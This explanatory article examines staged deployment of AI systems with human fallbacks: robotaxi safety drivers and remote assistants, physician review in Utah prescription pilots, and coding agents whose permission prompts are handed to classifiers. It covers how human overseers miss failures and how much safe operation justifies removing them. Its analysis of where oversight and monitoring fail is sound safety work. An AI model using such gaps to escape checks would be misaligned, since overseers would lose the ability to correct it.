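# Staged deployment with a human fallback, and whether the human catches failures

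## What a human fallback is and how staged deployment uses one

Staged deployment is the release of an AI system in steps, each with more autonomy, more users or harder conditions than the last. During the early steps, the developer or the organization using the system usually assigns a person, the human fallback, to notice, stop or correct the system's failures while it operates. For example, a robotaxi company puts a trained employee in the driver's seat of a test car. A clinic has a physician approve each prescription a program prepares. A software company makes its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's computer, wait for the user's approval before deleting a file.

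The human fallback is meant to keep the system's failures from hurting anyone while nobody yet knows how often it fails. The supervised period also produces the records a developer later uses to argue that the system can run alone. The removal decision is the decision to let the system run without the human fallback, or with a weaker one.

### Three jobs

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements, which vary in what the person sees and in what happens if the person does nothing.

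A continuous watcher follows everything the system does in real time. The standard example is the safety driver, a trained person in the driving seat of a test vehicle. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles introduced in April 2026, defines this person as someone who monitors the surroundings, supervises both the vehicle and its automated driving system, and can take over immediately. The engineering body SAE International calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Some robotaxi companies instead use a safety monitor, an employee aboard who can stop the car but may not be in the driving seat. The car keeps driving unless the watcher intervenes, so a failure takes effect if the watcher notices it too late.

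A reviewer sees one output at a time, and the system waits for an answer. Examples are a physician who signs off prescriptions and a user of a coding agent who answers permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action. How well this protects against failures depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each output before approving it, and approval often takes one click. Review looks like the safest of these arrangements because the output is held back if the reviewer does nothing.

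An on-call helper sees nothing until the system sends a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the robotaxi company's remote assistance staff do not monitor vehicles continuously. They answer specific questions from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo uses no remote drivers, a separate category in California's rules for people who steer and brake from a distance in real time.

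The weak point of the on-call helper is that a car sends no request if it misreads the road and its software detects no problem. Good designs add other triggers. In a Utah pilot, software from the company Legion renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to hand the case to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania, among other things, and whenever the patient asks for a human. The patient's request does not depend on the software detecting its own mistake.

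Some roles fall between these categories. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, describes the person in the driving seat of a "Level 3" car, which drives itself under set conditions but relies on a human to take over. This person must respond to the car's requests and to evident failures in the vehicle. That is less than a safety driver's duty of constant supervision but much more than a remote assistant's duty. Level 4 and 5 cars are designed without assuming that such a person is present.

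### The stages in each field

California's rules for self-driving vehicles are the clearest example of staged deployment. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver aboard, then test without a driver, and only then apply for commercial deployment, with a minimum mileage at each testing phase. The two testing phases differ in who responds when the driving system malfunctions or leaves the conditions it was designed for. The response is either to take over the driving or to bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. A safety driver can do either, but a driverless car has to stop itself, perhaps with advice from a remote assistant. The human fallback's job therefore changes from watching to being on call, and much less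 is known about the on-call version. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), which deals with prototypes of self-driving vehicles, covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, because SAE judged that too little was known about remote ones to offer even preliminary guidance.

Clinical AI usually moves from a silent trial to advising staff to autonomous use with audit. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the AI on live cases and records its output but hides it from staff, so it can't affect care. Hospitals do this because a model that does well on old data can do badly on new patients. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney blockage, in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected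 one, so 0.50 is no better than random guessing.) The infants' ages and the image format, among other things, had changed; after corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. The way silent trials are run varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, under many different names and with no formal guidelines for running one.

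Once staff see the output, it becomes advice that a clinician accepts or rejects. Few systems have gone further, but Utah plans to do so in a pilot with the company Doctronic that covers renewals of existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from two state offices to the medical licensing board, describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The pilot was still in the first phase when the letter was written in April 2026.

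Not everyone in medicine sees autonomy as the goal. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review of AI in joint replacement surgery, describes a pathway in which a tool must meet the requirements of each stage before it enters the next. At the end of the pathway, a surgeon is still in charge and the tool is still being audited. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, likewise write that the configurations "are not necessarily sequential" and that human review may remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses.

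Coding agents have moved from having users approve every action, to having them approve plans, to automated checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting for each. According to Anthropic's documentation, Manual mode asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent studies the problem and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it, so the user makes one large decision instead of many small ones. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The user is then something like an on-call helper, because Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

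These are stages in a looser sense than California's, since a user can move between the modes with a keystroke. Most people move when the default changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode from August 14, though it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI had released a similar option for its agent, Codex, in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now gives or refuses that approval in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the agent's permissions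 stay the same. It is still a decision to remove the human, because no person looks at most of those requests any more.

### The catch rate

The natural measure of how well a human fallback works is the catch rate, which is the share of real failures that the human stops before they cause harm, out of all the failures a human could have stopped. This rate excludes failures so sudden that no person could have prevented the harm.

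Suppose a company runs 10,000 test trips with safety drivers aboard. A trip counts as a failure if the car makes an error that would be likely to hurt someone unless the driver stepped in, and that an alert driver could have stopped.

| | The driver intervenes | The driver does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **The system fails** | 18 (caught) | 2 (missed) |
| **The system does not fail** | 82 (needless intervention) | 9,898 (uneventful trip) |

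The catch rate is 18 / (18 + 2) = 90%, which uses only the top row. The company's log of interventions holds only the left column, which totals 18 + 82 = 100.

Now imagine a second company, also with 10,000 trips and 100 interventions, 18 of which stopped a real failure, but whose drivers missed 42 failures instead of 2. Its catch rate is 18 / (18 + 42) = 30%, a third of the first company's. An analyst who correctly sorted every intervention into needed and needless still couldn't tell the two companies apart, because intervention logs don't include the failures that drivers missed.

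Trends are no easier to interpret. If interventions fall from 100 one year to 50 the next, the software may have improved, or the drivers may have stopped watching for failures.

For years, California required companies to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving started by either the person or the system. The rule covered all of them, including precautionary and routine ones. The California DMV dropped the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. This change should remove much of what falls in the lower left cell of the table, but it doesn't help fill the upper right one. Crash reports fill in part of that cell, but they miss failures that cause no crash,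 such as a car running a red light at an empty junction.

Completing the table requires finding the misses and working out which interventions were needed. Vehicle developers assess whether an intervention was needed through counterfactual simulation, which reconstructs what the system would have done had the person not intervened. In a silent trial, no clinician sees the model's output, so the hospital can count all of the model's errors where it can establish the right answer, but it doesn't learn how many of them a clinician would have caught.

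As with drivers, it can be hard to tell why reviewers rarely step in. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians change little in an AI's drafts, the drafts may be accurate or the clinicians may not be checking them properly. This matters for any rule that uses agreement to decide whether a deployment can advance to its next stage. In the Legion pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, but a physician who approved everything unread would meet that standard.

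A high catch rate is not enough by itself, either. A driver who grabbed the wheel on every trip would score 100%, but the test would be pointless. Psychologists who study the detection of rare events have long dealt with this problem through signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell real signals from false ones (sensitivity) from their readiness to respond at all (the criterion). *Beyond detection rate* argues that a detection rate alone hides the criterion. Reports on a human fallback should therefore give the number of needless interventions alongside the catch rate.

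In the table, removing the safety drivers raises the number of dangerous errors that nobody stops from 2 to 20 at the first company and from 42 to 60 at the second. The better the drivers are at catching errors, the less we can infer from a clean record with them aboard about how the car will do alone.

### Two reasons to doubt the person

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other available information contradicts it. It is mainly a concern with reviewers, who start from the machine's answer.

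People watching for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948 after asking people to watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then and explains that watchers may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, more reluctant to respond, or both. A safety driver in a good automated car has a similar task, and each improvement to the car makes the events the driver is watching for rarer.

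Neither effect proves that human fallbacks fail in practice. Safety drivers have training and work in shifts, and a physician may read a renewal more carefully than a volunteer watches a clock. But officials and companies often treat the person's presence as proof of safety. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Officials replying for the Utah Department of Commerce declined, saying that a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision and that this ensured the program was already operating safely. Their argument is sound only if the reviewing physicians catch the software's mistakes. Do people in these jobs catch the failures they are there to catch, and what data would justify removing them?

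## Probability models of a machine watched by a person

The simplest model of a supervised machine multiplies how often the machine fails by how often the person misses a failure:

harm rate = failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

For the first robotaxi company in the earlier example, this gives 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2 uncaught failures in 10,000 trips. A fuller version would add failures too sudden for anyone to stop and accidents people cause by intervening needlessly, such as by braking hard in front of a truck.

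Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a developer must show that its safety drivers respond to failures in time and then handle them adequately. Because a catch requires both, a driver who responds in time to 95% of failures and handles 95% of those adequately catches only about 90% of all failures.

The catch rate is conditional on the machine having failed, so the person's general accuracy, though much easier to measure, is not a substitute for it. A hospital is more likely to know what share of all cancers its radiologists find than what share they find of the cancers its software missed.

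### Why multiplying the two error rates is too hopeful

Suppose a program errs on 10% of cases and a physician also errs on 10%. Both err on the same case 1% of the time only if their errors are independent, meaning that the physician is no more likely to err on the cases the program gets wrong than on any others. Usually the physician is more likely to err on those cases, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both, and because the program's output changes what the physician looks at and how they judge it.

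A group at City University London studied both effects in breast cancer screening. A computer tool marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The tool is meant to point out cancers the reader might overlook. But the reader is also the only protection when the tool overlooks one, so the group's models also apply to a human fallback.

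Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, start with the chance that the tool and the reader both fail to notice a cancer:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the reader and the tool tend to miss the same cancers, zero if their misses are independent, and negative if each tends to catch the cancers the other misses. When it is negative, multiplying their miss rates overestimates the share of cancers that both miss. A mediocre tool that is good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could therefore be more useful than a more accurate tool that tends to miss the same cancers as the readers.

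This equation still assumes that the tool's marks have no influence on the reader's own search. Strigini and colleagues doubted that, so their second model gives the reader two error rates, one for cancers the tool has marked and one for cancers it has missed. They illustrated it with made-up figures of a realistic size:

| Type of cancer | Share of all cancers | Tool misses it | Reader misses it if the tool marked it | Reader misses it if the tool missed it |
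|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the tool misses 10.4% of cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 2.0% of cancers, but the table implies 4.8%. The catch rate, the share of the tool's misses that the reader finds, is therefore only 54%, although the reader finds 81% of all cancers.

If the developer improves the tool so that it misses only a tenth as many easy cancers, the share of cancers that both the tool and the reader miss falls from 4.8% to 3.8%. Yet the reader's catch rate drops from 54% to 20%, because most of the tool's remaining misses are difficult cancers. The reader's skill and attention haven't changed, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove that the person has stopped paying attention.

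The mix of cases also matters for staged deployment. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader with the same tool would miss 23.5% of all cancers instead of 18.9%. A developer can correct for such a change if it knows the new mix and people behave in the new stage as they did in the old one.

The group also ran experiments with real readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 screening professionals the mammograms of 60 patients, along with the tool's marks (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Another 19 read the same films without the tool. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed 20 of those cancers. The table gives the share of cancers for which readers recalled the patient.

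| What the tool did | Readers without the tool | Readers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

Even readers without the tool did much worse on the cancers it had missed, so some cancers were hard for both the readers and the tool. Readers with the tool did worse still on these cancers, perhaps because they took the absence of marks to mean the patient was healthy. They knew the tool from an earlier trial where it had missed only about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds.

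The evidence for shared difficulty is stronger than the evidence for the tool's influence. The researchers added the second group later, to check a surprising result from the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The readers without the tool may have been better to begin with, since they did slightly better on the cancers it had marked correctly, though that difference was not statistically significant. But the gap on unmarked cancers persisted, at 54% against 33%, when the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the films.

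Comparing each reader's decisions with and without the tool avoids the problem of unequal groups. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged the same 180 cases both ways. The trial had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that the tool slightly helped the 44 less discriminating readers, who caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. It hurt the six most discriminating readers, who caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The second result rests on only six people, its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after looking at the data. If that result is correct, an expert's performance without the machine overstates how well that expert would do as its fallback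 on hard cases.

Too much trust is only one possible cause. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) points out that false alarms take time to check, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Readers may also start to demand stronger evidence before they act on something the tool hasn't marked. Warning readers not to trust the tool would not help those who are short of time.

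### Rarer failures, weaker supervision

In the mammogram example, the reader was assumed to behave the same way after the tool improved. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, drops that assumption in the model of road testing that he and Osyk set out in their paper. In the model, the driver's catch rate depends on how often the car fails, and supervision gets harder as the car gets better.

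A car that makes a mistake every few minutes keeps its driver alert. A car that makes one a month gives the driver little reason to expect trouble, but it may still fail far too often to drive alone. Risk can therefore peak in the middle of development. By the end, failures are so rare that even an inattentive driver lets few through. These invented figures show the pattern:

| Stage | Failures per million miles | Catch rate | Harms per million miles with the driver | Harms per million miles without the driver |
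|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 100 | 98% | 2 | 100 |
| Late | 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |

Between the early and middle stages, failures become ten times rarer, but the share the driver misses grows twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, so harm doubles. Between the middle and late stages, failures again become ten times rarer, but the share the driver misses grows only fivefold, so harm halves. Harm rises whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

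The early and late cars have the same safety record with a driver aboard, although the early car would be a hundred times more dangerous without one. The late car's driver has the worst catch rate in the table but still prevents nine out of ten harms. So a low catch rate is a reason to improve supervision, and doesn't show that the car no longer needs it. The model implies that a company should tighten supervision as its car goes from poor to fairly good, even though relaxing it seems most reasonable then.

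Harm can peak, but it doesn't have to. If the catch rates in the last two rows were 99.5% and 97%, harm would fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.3. Koopman's curves are also hypothetical, and only measurements of real drivers could show which pattern a test program follows.

Models like these can show which quantities a developer needs to measure. They can also expose bad inferences, such as the idea that a better car always makes testing safer. But they can't supply the catch rate, and a rate measured in one stage may not apply to the next. Strigini and colleagues consider their model reliable for small changes to the machine or its use, but warn that larger changes may alter how people behave.

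### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, offered an explanation for weak supervision. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

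Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can surely also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

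Taking over is hard because manual skills fade without practice and because an operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who must suddenly take over lacks that understanding, and something has usually gone wrong already. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

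Researchers can test these claims by staging failures at different rates and counting how many the watchers notice. They can also test operators' skills before and after months of monitoring, or vary how much warning people get before they take over. Bainbridge cited studies for several of the steps but didn't test the argument as a whole. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, used case studies to argue that the problems persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Case studies can show that a problem still exists, but they can't measure how often people miss failures.

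Part of Bainbridge's argument is logical and harder to test. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, she asked, how can a person judge whether those decisions are acceptable? Checking a decision is often easier than making it, which weakens the objection. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a wall without being able to program its steering. The objection is stronger when checking takes the same skill as deciding, as when a reader must confirm that an unmarked mammogram shows no cancer.

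The argument as a whole applies best to people who must react quickly. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which gives more reason for optimism about a physician reviewing a prescription than about a safety driver.

### One helper, many machines

All these models pair one person with one machine. A remote assistance center shares its helpers among many cars, and a car may need help when every helper is busy.

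Suppose, using invented figures, that one helper serves 40 cars, each car asks a question once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The helper gets 20 questions an hour, which take 10 minutes to answer, and is free the rest of the time. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 40 cars ask at once. The helper needs 20 minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits almost 10 minutes for its turn.

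A single cause can affect all 40 cars together, so their questions can't be treated as independent. If they were independent, the chance that all 40 would come within the same 30 seconds would be about 1 in 10⁹⁵. That calculation fails for the same reason as multiplying the error rates of a program and a physician.

Pooling helpers in a bigger center works when one group of cars is quiet while another is busy, but in a citywide event every group is busy. At Waymo's ratio of one helper to 43 cars, each helper would have 43 questions to answer if every car asked at once, regardless of the center's size. To answer a fleet of 3,000 cars within a minute, at 30 seconds per question, a company would need 1,500 helpers.

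Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how many remote staff a fleet needs. They concluded that sharing staff takes far fewer people than putting a driver in every car, but that requests arriving in batches have a "pronounced effect" on performance. In their main example, each batch comes from one car, which sends several simulations of what might happen next to different people to answer. The center hires enough staff to keep the chance of exceeding its capacity below a chosen limit. This calculation no longer holds if the pattern of requests changes, as it would in a blackout.

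On December 20, 2025, a blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though the backlog may not have caused all of them (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*).

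Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

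Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also means that nobody checks some decisions Waymo once thought needed a person.

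## How much safe operation would justify removing the person

A developer who wants to remove the human fallback usually points to a long record without a serious failure. Such a record can only rule out failure rates so high that a serious failure would almost certainly have happened by now, and it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

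(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 10,000 trips. If the true rate were any higher, 10,000 trips in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

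Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm if a system is heavily used. If a coding agent completes 3,000 actions without destroying any data, its failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At a million actions a day, that would be 1,000 destructive actions. In the Legion pilot in Utah, 250 prescription renewals without a harmful error would rule out only error rates above 1.2%.

The best-known use of this calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. More common events need far fewer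 miles:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed to show a rate no worse than that, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% better, if events do occur | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and that the developer wants an 80% chance of proving it. The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the bound is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

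Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost that far. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's September figure of 271 million driverless miles. RAND's test also requires that the car stay the same throughout and that the record include no deaths, so the mileage alone doesn't show that Waymo has nearly passed. Waymo also drove those miles after removing the drivers, so they couldn't have justified the removal.

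### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before road tests begin, developers have already run simulations, driven on closed tracks and checked the backup systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the road record, but it normally requires a prior, which is a full probability distribution over possible failure rates. When the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which nobody can justify in detail.

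*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only two beliefs. The first is a confidence that the car meets some target, such as "I am 90% sure that its death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". The second is a lower limit on the death rate of any car, say one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail.

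Infinitely many distributions fit those two beliefs. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim the assessor wants to make, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody has died, that distribution has two points. It puts the 90% on a car that barely meets the target and the remaining 10% on a car that is barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to produce a record with no deaths.

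The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe and needs 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. A record without deaths must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely from the safe car as from the unsafe one. Over 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the unsafe one a 47% chance, which gives the required ratio. So 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure.

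The answer is very sensitive to the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from their formula:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the target | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

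Someone who is already 95% sure that a system is as safe as intended needs no road test. The method requires fewer test miles only because it counts evidence from elsewhere, so that evidence must be strong enough to justify the reduction. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved as safe as intended. They see the most promise in simple backup systems that use no machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional means. But they say more research is needed on how to justify beliefs this strong.

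By the same formula, an assessor who started at 90% would need about 1.6 billion miles after a death, instead of 69 million. The death counts so heavily against the car because, in the worst case consistent with the stated beliefs, a car that meets the target is so close to perfect that a death would be extremely unlikely. Few developers would drive that far with the same car anyway. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a death would require a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

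The problem is much smaller where the stakes are lower. The rule of three requires 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The conservative method requires about 830 if the assessor starts out 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Earning the next stretch

RAND's calculation is about a car's long-run death rate, but a company deciding on its next stage needs to know less than that. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much confidence an accident-free record gives in safe operation over the next limited stretch. If that stretch also passes without an accident, the longer record supports confidence in a longer one. They call this "confidence bootstrapping" and the stretch that the record supports the "confidence horizon".

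Their simplest version starts from the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose this is 90%, the system has made 10,000 trips without an accident, and the operator plans 50,000 more. The assessor doesn't estimate how often a fault would cause accidents if there were one, so the method again assumes the worst case. This is a fault rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause an accident soon. It has about a 70% chance of causing no accident in the first 10,000 trips and an 83% chance of causing at least one in the next 50,000. The clean record lowers the probability that the fault exists from 10% to about 7%, so the chance of an accident on the planned trips is about 7% × 83%, or 6%.

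The operator can be 94% confident of safe operation over a stretch five times as long as the record. An assessor who starts out 50% confident can be 95% confident only over a stretch a fifth as long as the record, and one who starts out 7% confident only over a stretch a twenty-fifth as long.

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles on a restricted site for two years. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, it reaches the horizon in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year, the horizon is never less than about 15 months away. A company can therefore limit its risk by growing more slowly.

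This works best for simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines and factories. Nobody can plausibly claim that a robotaxi's software has no dangerous faults, so for the first period of testing, Bishop and colleagues instead assume a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk. The argument fails later because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident, and in this model one accident destroys all confidence.

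Koopman rejects the approach for public roads. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on bootstrapping, he argues that relying on accident-free testing exposes other road users to undue risk, even when combined with a belief that the system is "probably perfect". The calculation partly supports this objection, because the case for the first stretch of operation rests almost entirely on the initial belief, and the public bears the risk that it is wrong. Such beliefs have been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they add the Boeing 737 MAX as another example.

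Koopman would base confidence in a vehicle on its safety case (the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is safe) rather than on test miles. That would probably catch some bad designs before they reach the road. But someone still has to judge the safety case before the first trip, and that judgment can be wrong too.

### Miles with a person aboard

All these calculations assume that the record comes from the system that will run alone. A record made with safety drivers describes the car and the driver together. With a catch rate of c, a clean record of n miles limits only the harm rate, the car's failure rate × (1 − c), to 3/n. The limit on the car's own failure rate is therefore

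3 / (n × (1 − c))

If the person catches 90% of failures that would otherwise be fatal, 275 million supervised miles without a death would show only that the car alone causes at most ten times as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Showing that the car alone is as safe as human drivers would take 2.75 billion such miles, or 27.5 billion if the person catches 99%.

A cautious analyst should therefore assume that drivers miss many failures when deciding whether supervised testing is safe, but that they catch nearly all of them when deciding whether the car can drive alone. Zhao and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own method, where the worst-case prior for one question can give an over-optimistic answer to another.

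Developers can learn more from supervised miles by using counterfactual simulation to count the crashes that drivers prevented. The count is only as reliable as the simulation's predictions of what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. Outsiders often can't tell which miles were supervised. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from the US road safety institute IIHS, companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive or whether those miles involved a human driver.

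### What an update does to the record

Developers change their software constantly, which raises the question of whether miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence of safety. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on a safety design for self-driving cars, takes the strictest view, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Applying that rule would be safe but would discard useful evidence, since many updates fix one fault and leave the rest of the system alone.

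Zhao and colleagues calculate a middle position. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the earlier example. The new version's requirement depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

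The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor strongly believed that the old version met its target but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles, and a company that updates its software every few weeks would have to drive that distance repeatedly.

Once the old version's record becomes extremely long, the worst case is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not. After that point, each additional mile in the old version's record increases the number of miles the new version must drive.

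A falling rate of disengagements doesn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues found that statistical models fitted to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements could be useful for planning tests. But a trend describes updates on average. The latest update may have made the car more dangerous, and the model wouldn't show this until the next failure.

Past safe operation also counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

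Removing the safety driver is also a change, and these methods can't use the supervised record as evidence that the vehicle is safe without one. They require a good reason to think that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one, but removing someone who catches failures should make it worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, if the assessor is at most 10% confident that the new arrangement is no worse, the worst-case confidence in it is zero, however long both records are.

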